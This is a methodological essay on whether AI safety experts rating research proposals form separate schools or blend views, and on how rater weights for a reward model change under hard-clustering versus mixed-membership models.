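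The more a panel's raters blend schools, the less their answers show about what the schools believe. Suppose members of school A approve each of two proposals with probability 0.9, and members of school B approve each with probability 0.1. In a rival description, members of school C approve the first proposal with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and members of school D do the reverse. If each rater belongs to only one school and the schools are equally large, 41% of raters approve both proposals under the first description and 9% under the second, so the two are easy to tell apart. If 90% of raters have a share between 0.25 and 0.75 in each school, the figures are about 26% and 24%. If every rater is an even blend, the figure is 25% under both, and the two descriptions predict exactly the same data.

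Galyardt is still fairly optimistic about small data sets. She concludes that a researcher can recover both the strategies and how much each student uses them from about 15 questions per student with prior information about one strategy, or 30 without it. In her study of 255 students finding least common multiples, the prior information was her assumption that students who used the correct method got the right answer about 91% of the time on average. The figure of 30 can't come from that study, since no student answered more than 16 questions.

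Galyardt's data also had the advantage of about 150 answers per question, along with solution times, because the students answered from a common set of 24 questions. The TASTE benchmark shows that a panel can provide plenty of information about each rater but very little about each proposal. Its raters scored about 54 proposals each on average, well above Galyardt's thresholds, while each proposal received only four ratings.

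### Careless raters who look like bridging researchers

A rater who answers at random approves half the proposals. With profiles of 0.9 and 0.1, solving 0.1 + 0.8*g* = 0.5 gives her an estimated share of 0.5 in each school, so she looks like a researcher who belongs equally to both. Collecting more of her answers narrows the uncertainty around this estimate but doesn't correct it. Similarly, a pure member of school A who answers half the questions at random approves 70% of A's favourites and gets an estimated share of 0.75 in A instead of 1.

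Proposals on which the schools agree distinguish a rater who blends two schools from one who answers at random. Suppose both schools approve each of 20 proposals with probability 0.9. A blended rater then approves about 18 of them, however much she draws on each school, and a random rater approves about 10. If we count anyone who approves at least 15 as reliable, we wrongly reject about 1% of blended raters and wrongly accept about 2% of random ones. With only ten such proposals and a cutoff of eight, these error rates rise to about 7% and 5%. The set should include some proposals that both schools reject, because otherwise a rater who approves everything would pass.

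The model can include this check through a reliability parameter *r*, the fraction of questions that a rater answers seriously. If she answers the rest at random, her probability of approving one of school A's favourites is

*r*(0.1 + 0.8*g*) + (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.5 + 0.8*r*(*g* − 0.5).

Ratings of disputed proposals therefore reveal only the product *r*(*g* − 0.5), which can be the same for a careless pure rater and a careful blended one. For proposals that both schools approve, the probability of approval is 0.5 + 0.4*r*, whatever the rater's shares. A rater who approves 70% of both kinds has an *r* of 0.5 and belongs wholly to school A. A rater who approves 70% of the disputed proposals and 90% of the agreed ones has an *r* of 1 and a 0.75 share in school A.

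This matters for TASTE because Baig and colleagues traced some of the disagreements to misreadings. A researcher who misreads a proposal may give it a score that neither school would give, or one that the other school would give. In the second case, the model would count her mistake as evidence that she belongs partly to that school.

A related method corrects for how raters use a scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a straight line for each rater that converts a shared reward model's score for an item into the score she would give. The slope shows how far she stretches or compresses the scale, and the offset shows how generous she is. A line fitted to few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average across raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the true variance across raters and *V* is the estimate's sampling variance.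 On ratings from 1,394 people, this method reduced prediction error by 8.6% compared with one line for everybody, while separate lines without the adjustment reduced it by 7.0%.

The method would help compare scores from different experts on a panel, but it can't replace a reliability parameter. A nearly flat line could mean that a rater uses a narrow part of the scale, scores carelessly, or has tastes that the shared reward model doesn't fit. The correction also doesn't change each rater's ranking of the proposals, as long as the slope is positive.

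### The prior and the number of bridging researchers

In a small panel, the assumed distribution of shares can largely determine how many bridging researchers the model finds. With two schools, a common choice is a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter α₀/2, where α₀ is the concentration. Higher values of α₀ mean more blended raters. Suppose a bridging researcher is anyone with a share between 0.25 and 0.75, and suppose a rater approves eight of ten proposals with known profiles of 0.9 and 0.1.

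| Beta parameter | Chance of bridging before she answers | Chance after eight approvals out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |

Depending on the parameter's value, the same ten answers could support calling her almost certainly a member of school A or very probably a bridging researcher. Estimating the parameter from the panel helps only a little, because ten raters provide only ten draws from the distribution. Even if we knew every share exactly and five of the ten raters were bridging researchers, a 95% confidence interval for their proportion in the wider field would run from 19% to 81%. This interval also assumes that the panel is a random sample of the field, which is rarely true of expert panels.

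Dharmawan and Chin show how strong this effect can be by simulating 100 data sets, each with one measurement from each of 2,000 people with graded memberships. When they fitted a correctly specified model with a published program's default priors, the results wrongly assigned each person to a single type every time. A weaker prior always avoided this error but left great uncertainty about how blended the population was. The true concentration was 3 or 6, and the upper limits of the 95% intervals ranged from 5.5 to 907. With the default priors, the results were still wrong even with 120,000 people in one setting and a million in the other.

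An expert panel collects many answers from each rater, so it should do better than these simulations did at the same size, but it might have only ten raters. A developer can at least fit the model under several priors and check whether the same people count as bridging researchers each time.

### Choosing the number of schools

The researcher also has to choose the number of schools, *K*. A common approach is to fit the model with different values of *K* and see which value best predicts ratings left out of the fitting. The comparison should include *K* = 1, because experts can disagree without belonging to different schools. On a panel of ten, three schools would have about three raters each, even if every expert belonged to only one school.

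The genetics tutorial argues that no true value of *K* exists for real data, and that the useful question is whether the model is a good enough approximation for the purpose. It also warns that looking at results for several values makes it easier to find support for what one already believes. For a panel, it is safer to choose the rule for selecting *K* before seeing the membership shares it gives each expert.

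The makeup of the sample affects the result as much as *K* does. In one study described in the tutorial, most of the people were Melanesian, with some East Asians and a single European group, the French. The program modeled the French as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians for every *K* from 2 to 9, and gave them their own profile only at *K* = 10. Nobody thinks the French descend from such a mixture. The sample included too few of them to justify a separate profile at smaller *K*, so the program approximated them with the profiles it had.

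The tutorial also simulates a population with half of its ancestry from a sampled group and half from an unsampled "ghost" population. The program gave almost the same result as for a population with 50%, 35% and 15% of its ancestry from three sampled groups, although the groups shown at 35% and 15% had contributed nothing to the ghost's descendants. The 35% group received the larger share because it was more closely related to the ghost.

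An expert panel can produce the same illusion. If a panel of interpretability and control researchers includes one committed agent-foundations researcher, the model may give her a share of 0.6 in the understanding-first school and 0.4 in the safeguards-first school. She would look like Noor, although she may have learned little from either school. A developer who gave bridging researchers more weight could give her more weight just because she is the only member of her school on the panel.

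In the genetic simulation, members of the ghost-descended population resembled one another more than their estimated shares predicted. Raters can be checked for the same excess similarity. With profiles of 0.9 and 0.1, two even blends should agree on about half of the disputed proposals. If they agree on at least 14 of 18, which would happen by chance only 1.5% of the time, they may belong to a third school. But ten raters form 45 pairs, and if all ten were even blends, at least one pair would agree that often about half the time, so one such pair is weak evidence of a third school.

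The only panelist from a school missing from the model has no one on the panel who shares her views. She may reject proposals that both known schools approve, but a careless rater does that too. Asking her to score some of those proposals again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two. A random rater repeats her first answer half the time, while someone with settled views, who approves each proposal with probability 0.9 or 0.1, does so 82% of the time. Repeating proposals on which the known schools disagree is less useful, because a rater split evenly between them who picks a school afresh for each answer is no more consistent than a random rater.

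### A panel the size of TASTE

TASTE has four ratings for each of its 135 proposals, 540 in total, and a pair of its raters had about 18 proposals in common on average.

If we already knew the schools' profiles, a rater's 54 or so ratings would be enough to estimate her share in each school fairly well. With profiles of 0.9 and 0.1 on every proposal, the standard error of a share near one half would be about 0.085. If the schools disagreed that strongly on only a third of the proposals, it would be about 0.15. If they disagreed on every proposal but only mildly, with profiles of 0.7 and 0.3, it would be about 0.17. Even these larger errors would let us distinguish a pure member of one school from a pure member of the other, but often not a share of 0.5 from one of 0.75.

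These figures are optimistic because raters scored proposals in sets of three, each set for one research question. If a rater's scores within a set have a correlation of 0.3, then 54 ratings contain about as much information as 34 independent ones. *Generalized Grade-of-Membership Estimation for High-dimensional Locally Dependent Data* (Chen, Huang and Gu, 2024) presents a fitting method that accounts for dependence among answers in the same set, but the method can't recover the lost information.

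The profiles are the larger problem because, with two schools and 135 proposals, 270 approval probabilities must be estimated from 540 ratings, along with a share for each of the ten raters. Scores from 1 to 5 contain more information than yes-or-no answers, but not enough to change this. A latent class model has nearly as many unknowns, so hard clustering doesn't solve the problem either. A more practical model would give each school one level of approval for each agenda. With the three agendas in TASTE, that leaves six approval probabilities, but it ignores differences between proposals on the same agenda.

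A panel of this size can at least show whether some raters consistently agree with each other. The table gives the expected number of agreements on 18 disputed proposals.

| Pair of raters | Profiles of 0.9 and 0.1 | Profiles of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, same school | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Pure, different schools | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| One an even blend | 9 | 9 |

Chance alone moves these numbers by about two in either direction, so we could easily see strong opposition between schools but could not detect mild opposition from any single pair.

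Average agreement can't show whether raters were mostly guessing or split into opposed schools. In TASTE, raters' preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion, which could mean either. Two strongly opposed schools of five raters each would produce average agreement of about 46%, also close to chance, because agreement within schools would cancel out disagreement between them. Agreement within each of the 45 pairs of raters would distinguish the two explanations. If raters were guessing, nearly every pair would agree about 50% of the time, but if they belonged to opposed schools, some pairs would agree about 82% of the time and the rest about 18%. AI safety researchers could check this, as Baig and colleagues offer them the underlying ratings on request. The ratings from before the discussions are better for this, since afterwards two raters may agree because one persuaded the other.

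### Designing a more informative panel

The same 540 ratings could reveal more if raters shared more proposals. For example, all ten raters could score a common core of 30 proposals, and four raters could score each of 60 others. Each rater would still score 54 proposals, but each pair would share about 38 proposals instead of 18, and every core proposal would have ten ratings. However, the panel would cover 90 proposals rather than 135.

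The core could include ten proposals on which the schools should agree, five clearly strong and five clearly weak. A weak proposal could be one that merely repeats a well-known public paper, since raters following TASTE's instructions would penalise it. The other 20 should be proposals the schools are likely to dispute, with ten favoured by each school.

Recruiting likely pure raters would help even more. A developer could invite two or three committed members of each school and use their ratings to estimate that school's profile. This kind of prior information let Galyardt manage with fewer questions. The developer should choose these members by their published arguments, because choosing them by their ratings would make the analysis circular. A well-known advocate of one school may still hold some of another's views, so the developer could also check whether the members chosen for each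 school agree with one another.

The schools should also have similar numbers of raters. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026) finds that, in a related model for continuous data, the difficulty of recovering shares depends on how far apart the groups are and how balanced their sizes are. If a panel like TASTE's had nine raters from one school and one from the other, the lone rater would score 54 proposals, leaving 81 with no rating from her school.

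Baig and colleagues recommend building future panels around researchers' narrower areas of expertise, which should reduce misreadings and uninformed scores. But if interpretability researchers rate only interpretability proposals and control researchers rate only control proposals, the two groups never judge the same work. If their scores differ, we can't tell from the ratings whether the groups have different standards or the proposals differ in quality. A panel meant to study schools needs some raters to judge work outside their specialty, with enough time and background material to do it carefully.

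## Evidence on whether experts fall into separate groups or blend

No published study appears to have compared a latent class model with a mixed-membership model on AI safety researchers' ratings of research. The available evidence comes from a few surveys, a study of co-authorship, a small data set of rated arguments, and research on voters and shoppers. Most of it describes averages or correlations, which separate groups and blends can produce equally well.

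### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to hide some of each rater's answers, fit both models to the rest, and compare the probabilities they give to the hidden answers. Comparing probabilities can show differences that counting correct predictions would miss. Suppose Noor approves 60% of the proposals that school A favours, while pure members of A approve 90% and pure members of B approve 10%. After six approvals out of ten, the latent class model assigns her to A with near certainty and gives her a 0.89 chance of approving the next proposal, whereas the GoM model gives her 0.6. Both models predict approval and are right 60% of the time, but the latent class model gives each of her rejections a probability of only 0.11. Over many answers, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to her actual answers is 0.39 for the latent class model and 0.51 for the GoM model.

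A fair comparison should include latent class models with more than two classes, since a third class could fit Noor just as well as a blend. With 20 proposals, a three-class model estimates 60 approval probabilities, while a model with two blended schools estimates 40. If three or four classes still predict the hidden answers worse than two blended schools do, the blend is the better description.

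Another test is whether raters who score in the middle range on one set of proposals also do so on another. The table shows how often a rater's estimated share in A would fall between 0.25 and 0.75 on one set of ten disputed proposals, and how often it would do so on both of two separate sets.

| Rater | In the middle on one set | In the middle on both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure member of A | 7% | 0.5% |
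| Share of 0.8 in A | 50% | 25% |
| Even blend | 89% | 79% |

An expert who belongs wholly to one school but scores in the middle of the scale by chance will usually score near her school's end on the second set of ratings. If the second set comes a year or two later, it can also help identify people who have changed schools. If we pooled the old and new ratings of someone who moved from school A to school B, she would look like an even blend, even though she belonged wholly to one school at each time.

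If experts blend views from both schools, many raters would also fall in the middle of the range rather than at the ends. Careless raters fall there too, so this counts as evidence of blending only after checking how raters judge proposals that both schools approve.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

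The clusters are groups of statements, not groups of people. Field calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of statements and linked pairs whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The "tool" statements were linked to one another, as were the "agent" statements. Field did not assign respondents to the viewpoints, so there is no count of how many fitted neither.

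Correlations of this size are compatible with both kinds of model. Suppose each answer is yes or no. Two answers would have a correlation of 0.25 if half the respondents belonged to a school whose members say yes with probability 0.75 and half to one whose members say yes with probability 0.25. The correlation would be the same if every respondent were a blend of two more extreme schools, with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.07, and respondents' shares in the first school were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

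Field's percentages show that many respondents didn't hold one complete set of beliefs. Of the respondents, 77% agreed with the "agent" statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed with the "tool" statement that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. This is only weak evidence of blending, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it without contradiction.

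Only 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their answers were far from everyone else's. On whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, they averaged 1.29 out of 5, against 2.93 for academics. Safety researchers may therefore look like one group from outside, but a sample this small, drawn mostly from one fellowship, can't show how the field divides internally.

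An earlier survey by the company AE Studio did reach alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruited about 125 of them, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong, and asked how promising they found various research directions. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on current methods, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theoretical work. They also predicted this order well.

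A ranking of averages can't show whether the respondents formed groups. Their success in predicting the order can't show this either, because members of rival schools can agree about which work is popular.

However, Berg and colleagues made the anonymised answers public, so anyone could fit both kinds of model to them. The answers are more than two years old and concern broad directions rather than particular proposals, but this would still be one of the easiest tests to run.

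A more recent survey, *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (September 2026), has a similar limitation. It comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. The survey reports the answers of 14 invited researchers and 1,444 votes from a wider community across 15 polls, about 96 votes per poll. Participants rated their agreement from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and CaML calculated the average and standard deviation for each statement.

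The community was most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. We can't tell from this figure alone whether voters formed camps, because votes spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and two equal camps at −3 and +3 would have one of 3. CaML also plotted the votes and describes two opposing camps on this question. But members of a school agree across many questions, and CaML did not report whether the same people voted together on other statements.

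CaML acknowledges that its panel was probably more interested in animals and in the risk of vast future suffering than alignment researchers generally are. The community votes all came from one website, the EA Forum, and may be skewed in the same way. CaML also could not tell neutral participants from uncertain ones, since either might choose the middle of the scale, so some participants who seem to blend two schools may only be unsure what to think.

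*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest survey to a panel that rates research. It asked 53 experts to score the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. The experts made 546 assessments, about ten each. If they had picked areas at random, two experts would have had about one area in common. Because they chose their own fields, some pairs would share several areas and others none. The overlap is too small to work out who agrees with whom, and it would be smallest between experts in different fields, where a difference between schools would matter most.

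### Who works with whom

Publication records cover far more people than the surveys. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted each paper's safety and ethics keywords, and labelled a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" otherwise. They gave authors similar labels based on all their papers.

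The results seem to support both separate groups and blending. In the author network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same field. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply an overall figure of exactly 83.1% if every author counts as either safety or ethics. The calculation therefore probably left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. If so, the 83.1% shows how separate the two fields look when hard clustering leaves no mixed authors.

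The 51% figure includes many authors whose share in the other field would be tiny, because an author with ten safety papers counts as mixed if one of them contains a single ethics keyword. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, which suggests that many mixed authors wrote some papers on safety and others on ethics. They would then resemble Noor, who changes her standards by topic, more than someone whose views fall between two schools on every question. The divide between safety and ethics is also wider than the divides between alignment agendas, and coauthors can judge research differently.

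The 2025 Shallow review sorts alignment work into a tree of about 70 agendas, in which people and papers can appear in several places, according to its *Methodology* page. The reviewers tried automated clustering, but it "wasn't very good", and an AI model's attempt to revise the categories to fit the papers also disappointed them, so they sorted the work by hand.

This failure is weak evidence that agendas lack sharp boundaries. The page gives few details of the method, and a poor algorithm can miss groups that exist. The reviewers were also sorting papers, not raters. Their explanation of what defines an agenda is stronger evidence. It can be similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so a paper could belong with one agenda for its methods and another for its aims. The top-level categories also changed between reviews. The 2024 review separated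 "control" from "understanding", much like the two schools in Noor's example, whereas the 2025 review separates "black-box" from "white-box" work, according to whether researchers look inside the model.

People can also hold arguments from opposing sides without contradicting themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and paired optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones. Among pairs from different speakers, 82% were contradictory on existential risk, 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. A few guests voiced both kinds of conclusion on the same topic. Podcast guests don't represent a panel of safety researchers well, but the result is a reason not to infer a person's whole outlook from one opinion.

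### A data set of rated arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides scores from individual raters. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics, where no agreed method can settle the question. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the critique's target was to the text and how strong the objection was.

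Six people supplied the 1,458 ratings, and Cooper supplied 946 of them. Four people rated all 52 critiques in a test set, and two others rated part of it. Four raters can't show whether the experts in a field fall into separate groups or blend views from several schools, because each school would have only one or two members.

The comparisons with Cooper show no sign of separate groups. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two people's ratings as a weighted average of their differences on the scales, with 0 meaning complete agreement. The three colleagues who had rated the most critiques in common with Cooper were at distances of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 from her first ratings. These distances are too similar to suggest that some of the three shared her outlook and others opposed it, although the three had rated different critiques.

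Much of the initial disagreement came from misunderstanding or haste. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the test set before seeing anyone else's, and their average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The raters then discussed their differences in writing and in seven to eight hours of meetings. All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had arisen because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. For one critique, raters came to agree closely about its strength but still disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

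This suggests that people with different convictions can judge arguments similarly if they take enough care. Proposals may be harder to judge similarly, because their value depends on what will work, and different expectations about this were the largest single cause of disagreement in TASTE.

The data don't include a clean retest, because when Cooper checked her ratings she could consult the judgments of AI models and was looking for mistakes rather than rating the critiques afresh. The data set is better suited to the narrower question of whether two people differ consistently by topic. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, enough to see whether one of them is regularly harsher on, say, arguments about consciousness.

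*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the data set to score AI models by comparing their ratings of 747 critiques with those of one reference rater. A model can therefore score well by learning that rater's outlook, whether or not the outlook belongs to a wider school.

### Voters and shoppers

Researchers studying political opinion have gone further and fitted mixed-membership models to survey responses. Gross and Manrique-Vallier analysed a 1983 survey that asked Americans about equality, hard work and the role of government. Respondents could agree, disagree or say they couldn't decide.

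Gross and Manrique-Vallier tried two to five profiles and chose three by inspecting the results, although a formal index favoured two. They called the two main profiles conservative and liberal, and estimated that they accounted for 60% and 37% of the answers. The third mostly described people who couldn't decide, and only five of the 279 respondents belonged mainly to it.

They report that one profile dominated most people's membership, but they don't count how many people blended profiles. Their fitted distribution implies that about a quarter of people had a share between 0.25 and 0.75 in the conservative profile. This estimate is rough, since moving the concentration parameter up or down by one standard deviation changes it to about a third or a fifth. So even in an area with two well-known camps, the model places a substantial minority between them.

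The study doesn't show that the minority were really blends, because Gross and Manrique-Vallier did not fit a latent class model for comparison. They explain that their model attributes to a person's internal complexity answers that a latent class analysis would treat as errors. This is an assumption of the model, so a conservative who misread two questions would also gain a small liberal share.

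The profiles also overlapped, with pure conservatives and pure liberals probably sharing the same most common answer on 14 of the 19 statements. They differed most clearly on how things are rather than how they should be. For example, 77% of pure conservatives but only 19% of pure liberals agreed that people who don't get ahead mostly have themselves to blame. If research schools overlap in a similar way, a panel's ratings of an ordinary mix of proposals may provide little information about any member's shares, because the schools will agree on most of the proposals.

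In marketing, *Explaining Preference Heterogeneity with Mixed Membership Modeling* (Dotson, Büschken and Allenby, 2017) uses a grade-of-membership model to explain why people prefer different products. It estimates each person's membership shares from other information about them and uses the shares to help predict which product features that person would value. The combined model fitted better than its competitors, and the published version applies the approach to two data sets of product choices.

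This result supports using shares to summarize people's backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether preferences form clusters. On an expert panel, the equivalent would be to estimate Noor's shares from her publications and past jobs, then use them to predict her ratings. If the shares predicted new ratings better than a single label such as "interpretability researcher", they would be useful whether or not Noor's opinions are literally a blend.

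The Senate study by Heller and colleagues is still the closest thing to a direct comparison, and in it the blended model narrowly outperformed the model with separate classes. Senators vote under party pressure, which should favour clear groups, so even a small advantage for the blended model is notable, though it comes from only one data set.

### Groups, blends and the missing test

There are good reasons to expect experts to fall into separate groups. New researchers often learn from a few mentors on the same fellowship, then join an employer with its own research plan. They read the same forums, where they see some arguments many times and others rarely. Publication records are consistent with such groups, at least for the wider divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they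 removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If people who connect schools are this rare, a model with a few separate groups might misdescribe only a handful of raters.

But the same institutions also mix people from different schools. A researcher who changes teams, as Noor did, takes her earlier training with her, and a large employer may have teams working on several agendas in one building. The Shallow review lists people under several agendas. Over 55% of the researchers in AE Studio's survey thought that alignment should draw on more disciplines, which suggests some openness to other approaches but doesn't show that they had learned from several schools.

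How these studies selected people makes it harder to weigh the case for separate groups against the case for blending. AE Studio and CaML each relied heavily on a single forum, which would tend to hide differences between schools by missing people who don't use it. Roytburg and Miller looked for a divide between two fields they had defined in advance, which would tend to make separation easier to see. Neither kind of study measures how the same people judge a range of proposals, which is what a reward model would learn from.

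The evidence counts against the strictest form of hard clustering, in which every researcher holds all the views of one school. It doesn't show that giving each researcher shares in two or three schools would predict ratings better than adding a few more groups. AI safety probably has recognisable communities with some people between them, but those people could be 5% of a panel or half of it. An inexpensive first test would be to hide some of the public answers to AE Studio's survey and compare how well each kind of model predicts them. If blends did no better than three or four classes, the case for modelling researchers as blends would be much weaker.

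## How much weight a bridging researcher gets

If a developer averages the scores of ten raters, each rater has a weight of 0.1, and sorting the raters into schools changes nobody's influence. Sorting matters when the developer gives each school equal weight, protects the smaller school, or trains a separate reward model for each school.

A developer might give each school equal weight because the makeup of a panel is partly accidental. Suppose six of the ten raters belong to school A. Under simple averaging, school A has 60% of the weight, and recruiting ten more of its members would raise this to 80% without adding a new point of view. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies the same problem on online platforms, where a campaign can post thousands of variations of one claim. One rule it describes, class-uniform weighting,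 divides the total weight equally among groups of equivalent items, and then equally within each group. Applied to raters, this gives each school equal weight.

A developer who trains one AI system to do research needs a single ranking of proposals, so somebody has to decide how much each rater counts. Barreto and colleagues propose fitting a reward model to each user. They point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a shared model must either disappoint the 49% every time or, by alternating, disappoint everyone about half the time. Separate models would avoid the decision about weights, but they wouldn't give the developer a single ranking.

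### The weight formula

Under hard clustering, equal weight per school gives each member of a school with *n* members a weight of 1/(*Kn*), where *K* is the number of schools. Under mixed membership, a rater contributes to every school's average in proportion to her share in it. Let *g*ᵢₖ be rater *i*'s share in school *k*, and let *G*ₖ be the school's total membership, the sum of all raters' shares in it. If *x*ᵢ is rater *i*'s score for a proposal, the school's average score is

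Σᵢ *g*ᵢₖ *x*ᵢ / *G*ₖ.

Averaging the *K* schools equally and collecting everything that multiplies *x*ᵢ gives rater *i*'s weight:

*w*ᵢ = Σₖ (1/*K*) × *g*ᵢₖ / *G*ₖ.

The raters' weights add up to one. A bridging researcher's membership shares across the schools also add up to one, so she is not counted twice.

Suppose a panel has six pure members of school A, two pure members of school B, and two researchers split evenly between the schools, one of whom is Noor. School A's total membership is 6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7, and school B's is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. Noor's weight is ½ × (0.5/7 + 0.5/3), or about 0.119.

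| Rule | Each pure A rater | Each even blend | Each pure B rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hard clustering, blends in A | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.250 |
| Hard clustering, blends in B | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Mixed membership | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 |

Hard clustering can halve or double Noor's weight, depending on which school it puts her in. If it puts both blended raters in school A, the two pure B raters together hold half the total weight. If it puts one in each school, two people with the same outlook get weights of 0.071 and 0.167.

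With two schools, the mixed-membership weight of a rater split evenly between them is always midway between the weights of a pure rater from each school. If the schools have equal total membership, every rater has the same weight, however much they blend the two.

### Either side of 50%

Few bridging researchers are split exactly evenly between schools. The table shows how each of the two bridging researchers' weights changes with their share in school A. Hard clustering assigns each researcher to the school where they have the larger share.

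| Share in A | Hard clustering | Mixed membership | Averaging over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| 0.49 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.166 |
| 0.51 | 0.0625 | 0.119 | 0.165 |
| 0.70 | 0.0625 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.0625 | 0.080 | 0.083 |

Suppose two bridging researchers have memberships of 0.49 and 0.51 in the same school. Hard clustering gives the second half the weight of the first, while mixed membership gives the second less than 1% less. Even with as many ratings per person as in TASTE, chance would largely decide which side of the cutoff each of them falls on.

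The last column uses a method from Berriaud and colleagues, who also consider a single threshold too brittle for borderline cases. Their method needs only a distance between each pair of items, not profiles or shares. For every threshold up to a limit, it links all pairs of items that are closer than the threshold, treats two items as equivalent if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items, and applies class-uniform weighting. It then averages the results. In the table, the distance between two raters is the difference between their shares in A, and all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally.

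This method changes the weights gradually, but it gives even blends 0.167 each, as much as the pure B raters. At nearly every threshold, it treats the two blends as a separate group and gives them a third of the total weight. A developer who thinks bridging researchers hold a third point of view might welcome this, but one who thinks they repeat parts of two existing views would not.

The method could also give too much weight to careless raters. Someone who answers at random disagrees with everybody about half the time, so she could look like the only member of a distinctive school. Berriaud and colleagues say their rules deal only with redundancy and leave quality to a separate step.

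Some abruptness is hard to avoid if each group must keep a fixed total weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* with four points, which we can think of as one rater from school B and three from school A who nearly agree. The school B rater gets a weight of one half. If two of the A raters are almost identical, they share a quarter and the third gets the other quarter. If all three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. The two panels can be as similar as we like, yet the third A rater's weight is one and a half times as large in the first as in the second. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement that a group's total stay fixed when near-copies join it. They instead require that similar items get similar weights and that a new near-copy barely change the weights of distant items.

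### Leaving blends out

Q methodology, a technique for finding the distinct points of view in a group, often gives no weight to people who bridge schools. Respondents rank statements, usually 40 to 80, from most agree to most disagree. The researcher looks for groups of people with similar rankings. Each group defines a "factor", which corresponds to a school, and a person's "loading" on a factor is the correlation between her ranking and the factor's.

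Zabala's *qmethod* describes how researchers "flag" the people whose rankings will define each factor. The automatic rule flags a person for a factor if their loading on it is above 1.96/√*N*, where *N* is the number of statements, and the square of that loading is greater than the sum of the squares of their other loadings. Researchers may consider people who load highly on several factors "confounding" and leave them unflagged, which excludes them from the factor summaries.

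Suppose a respondent has loadings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on three factors. The square of the largest, 0.36, is less than the sum of the other two squares, 0.41, so the rule excludes her. With only two factors, the second condition requires only that one loading be larger than the other. Someone with loadings of 0.61 and 0.59 counts fully as a representative of the first factor, much as she would under hard clustering, unless the researcher removes her by hand.

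If a developer left both blends out of the ten-person panel, each pure A rater would have a weight of 0.083 and each pure B rater 0.25. Excluding the blends makes more sense for the original purpose of Q methodology. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, explain that flagging is meant to maximise the differences between factors, and that the method maps the range of views without estimating how common each one is. Researchers can use everyone's rankings instead, but fewer do because the factors come out less distinct. A developer who used the summaries to rank proposals would be treating a description of the main positions as a vote that excluded everyone between them.

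People who pass the test still get very different weights. In Brown's introduction to the method, a person with loading *f* has a weight of *f*/(1 − *f*²) in the factor's summary. In Brown's made-up example, five rankings define one factor. The ranking with the highest loading, 0.93, has a weight of 6.88, which is 42% of the total. The one with the lowest loading, 0.72, has a weight of 1.50, or 9%. A bridging researcher whose views were a perfectly consistent, even blend of two unrelated factors would have a loading of 0.71 on each, so even if the analyst included her, her weight in each summary would be only 1.41.

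### Averaging profiles instead of people

Mixed-membership models include raters who blend schools, but near-pure raters still influence the schools' profiles most. Nearly all of a pure B rater's answers are evidence about school B, while Noor's could come from either school.

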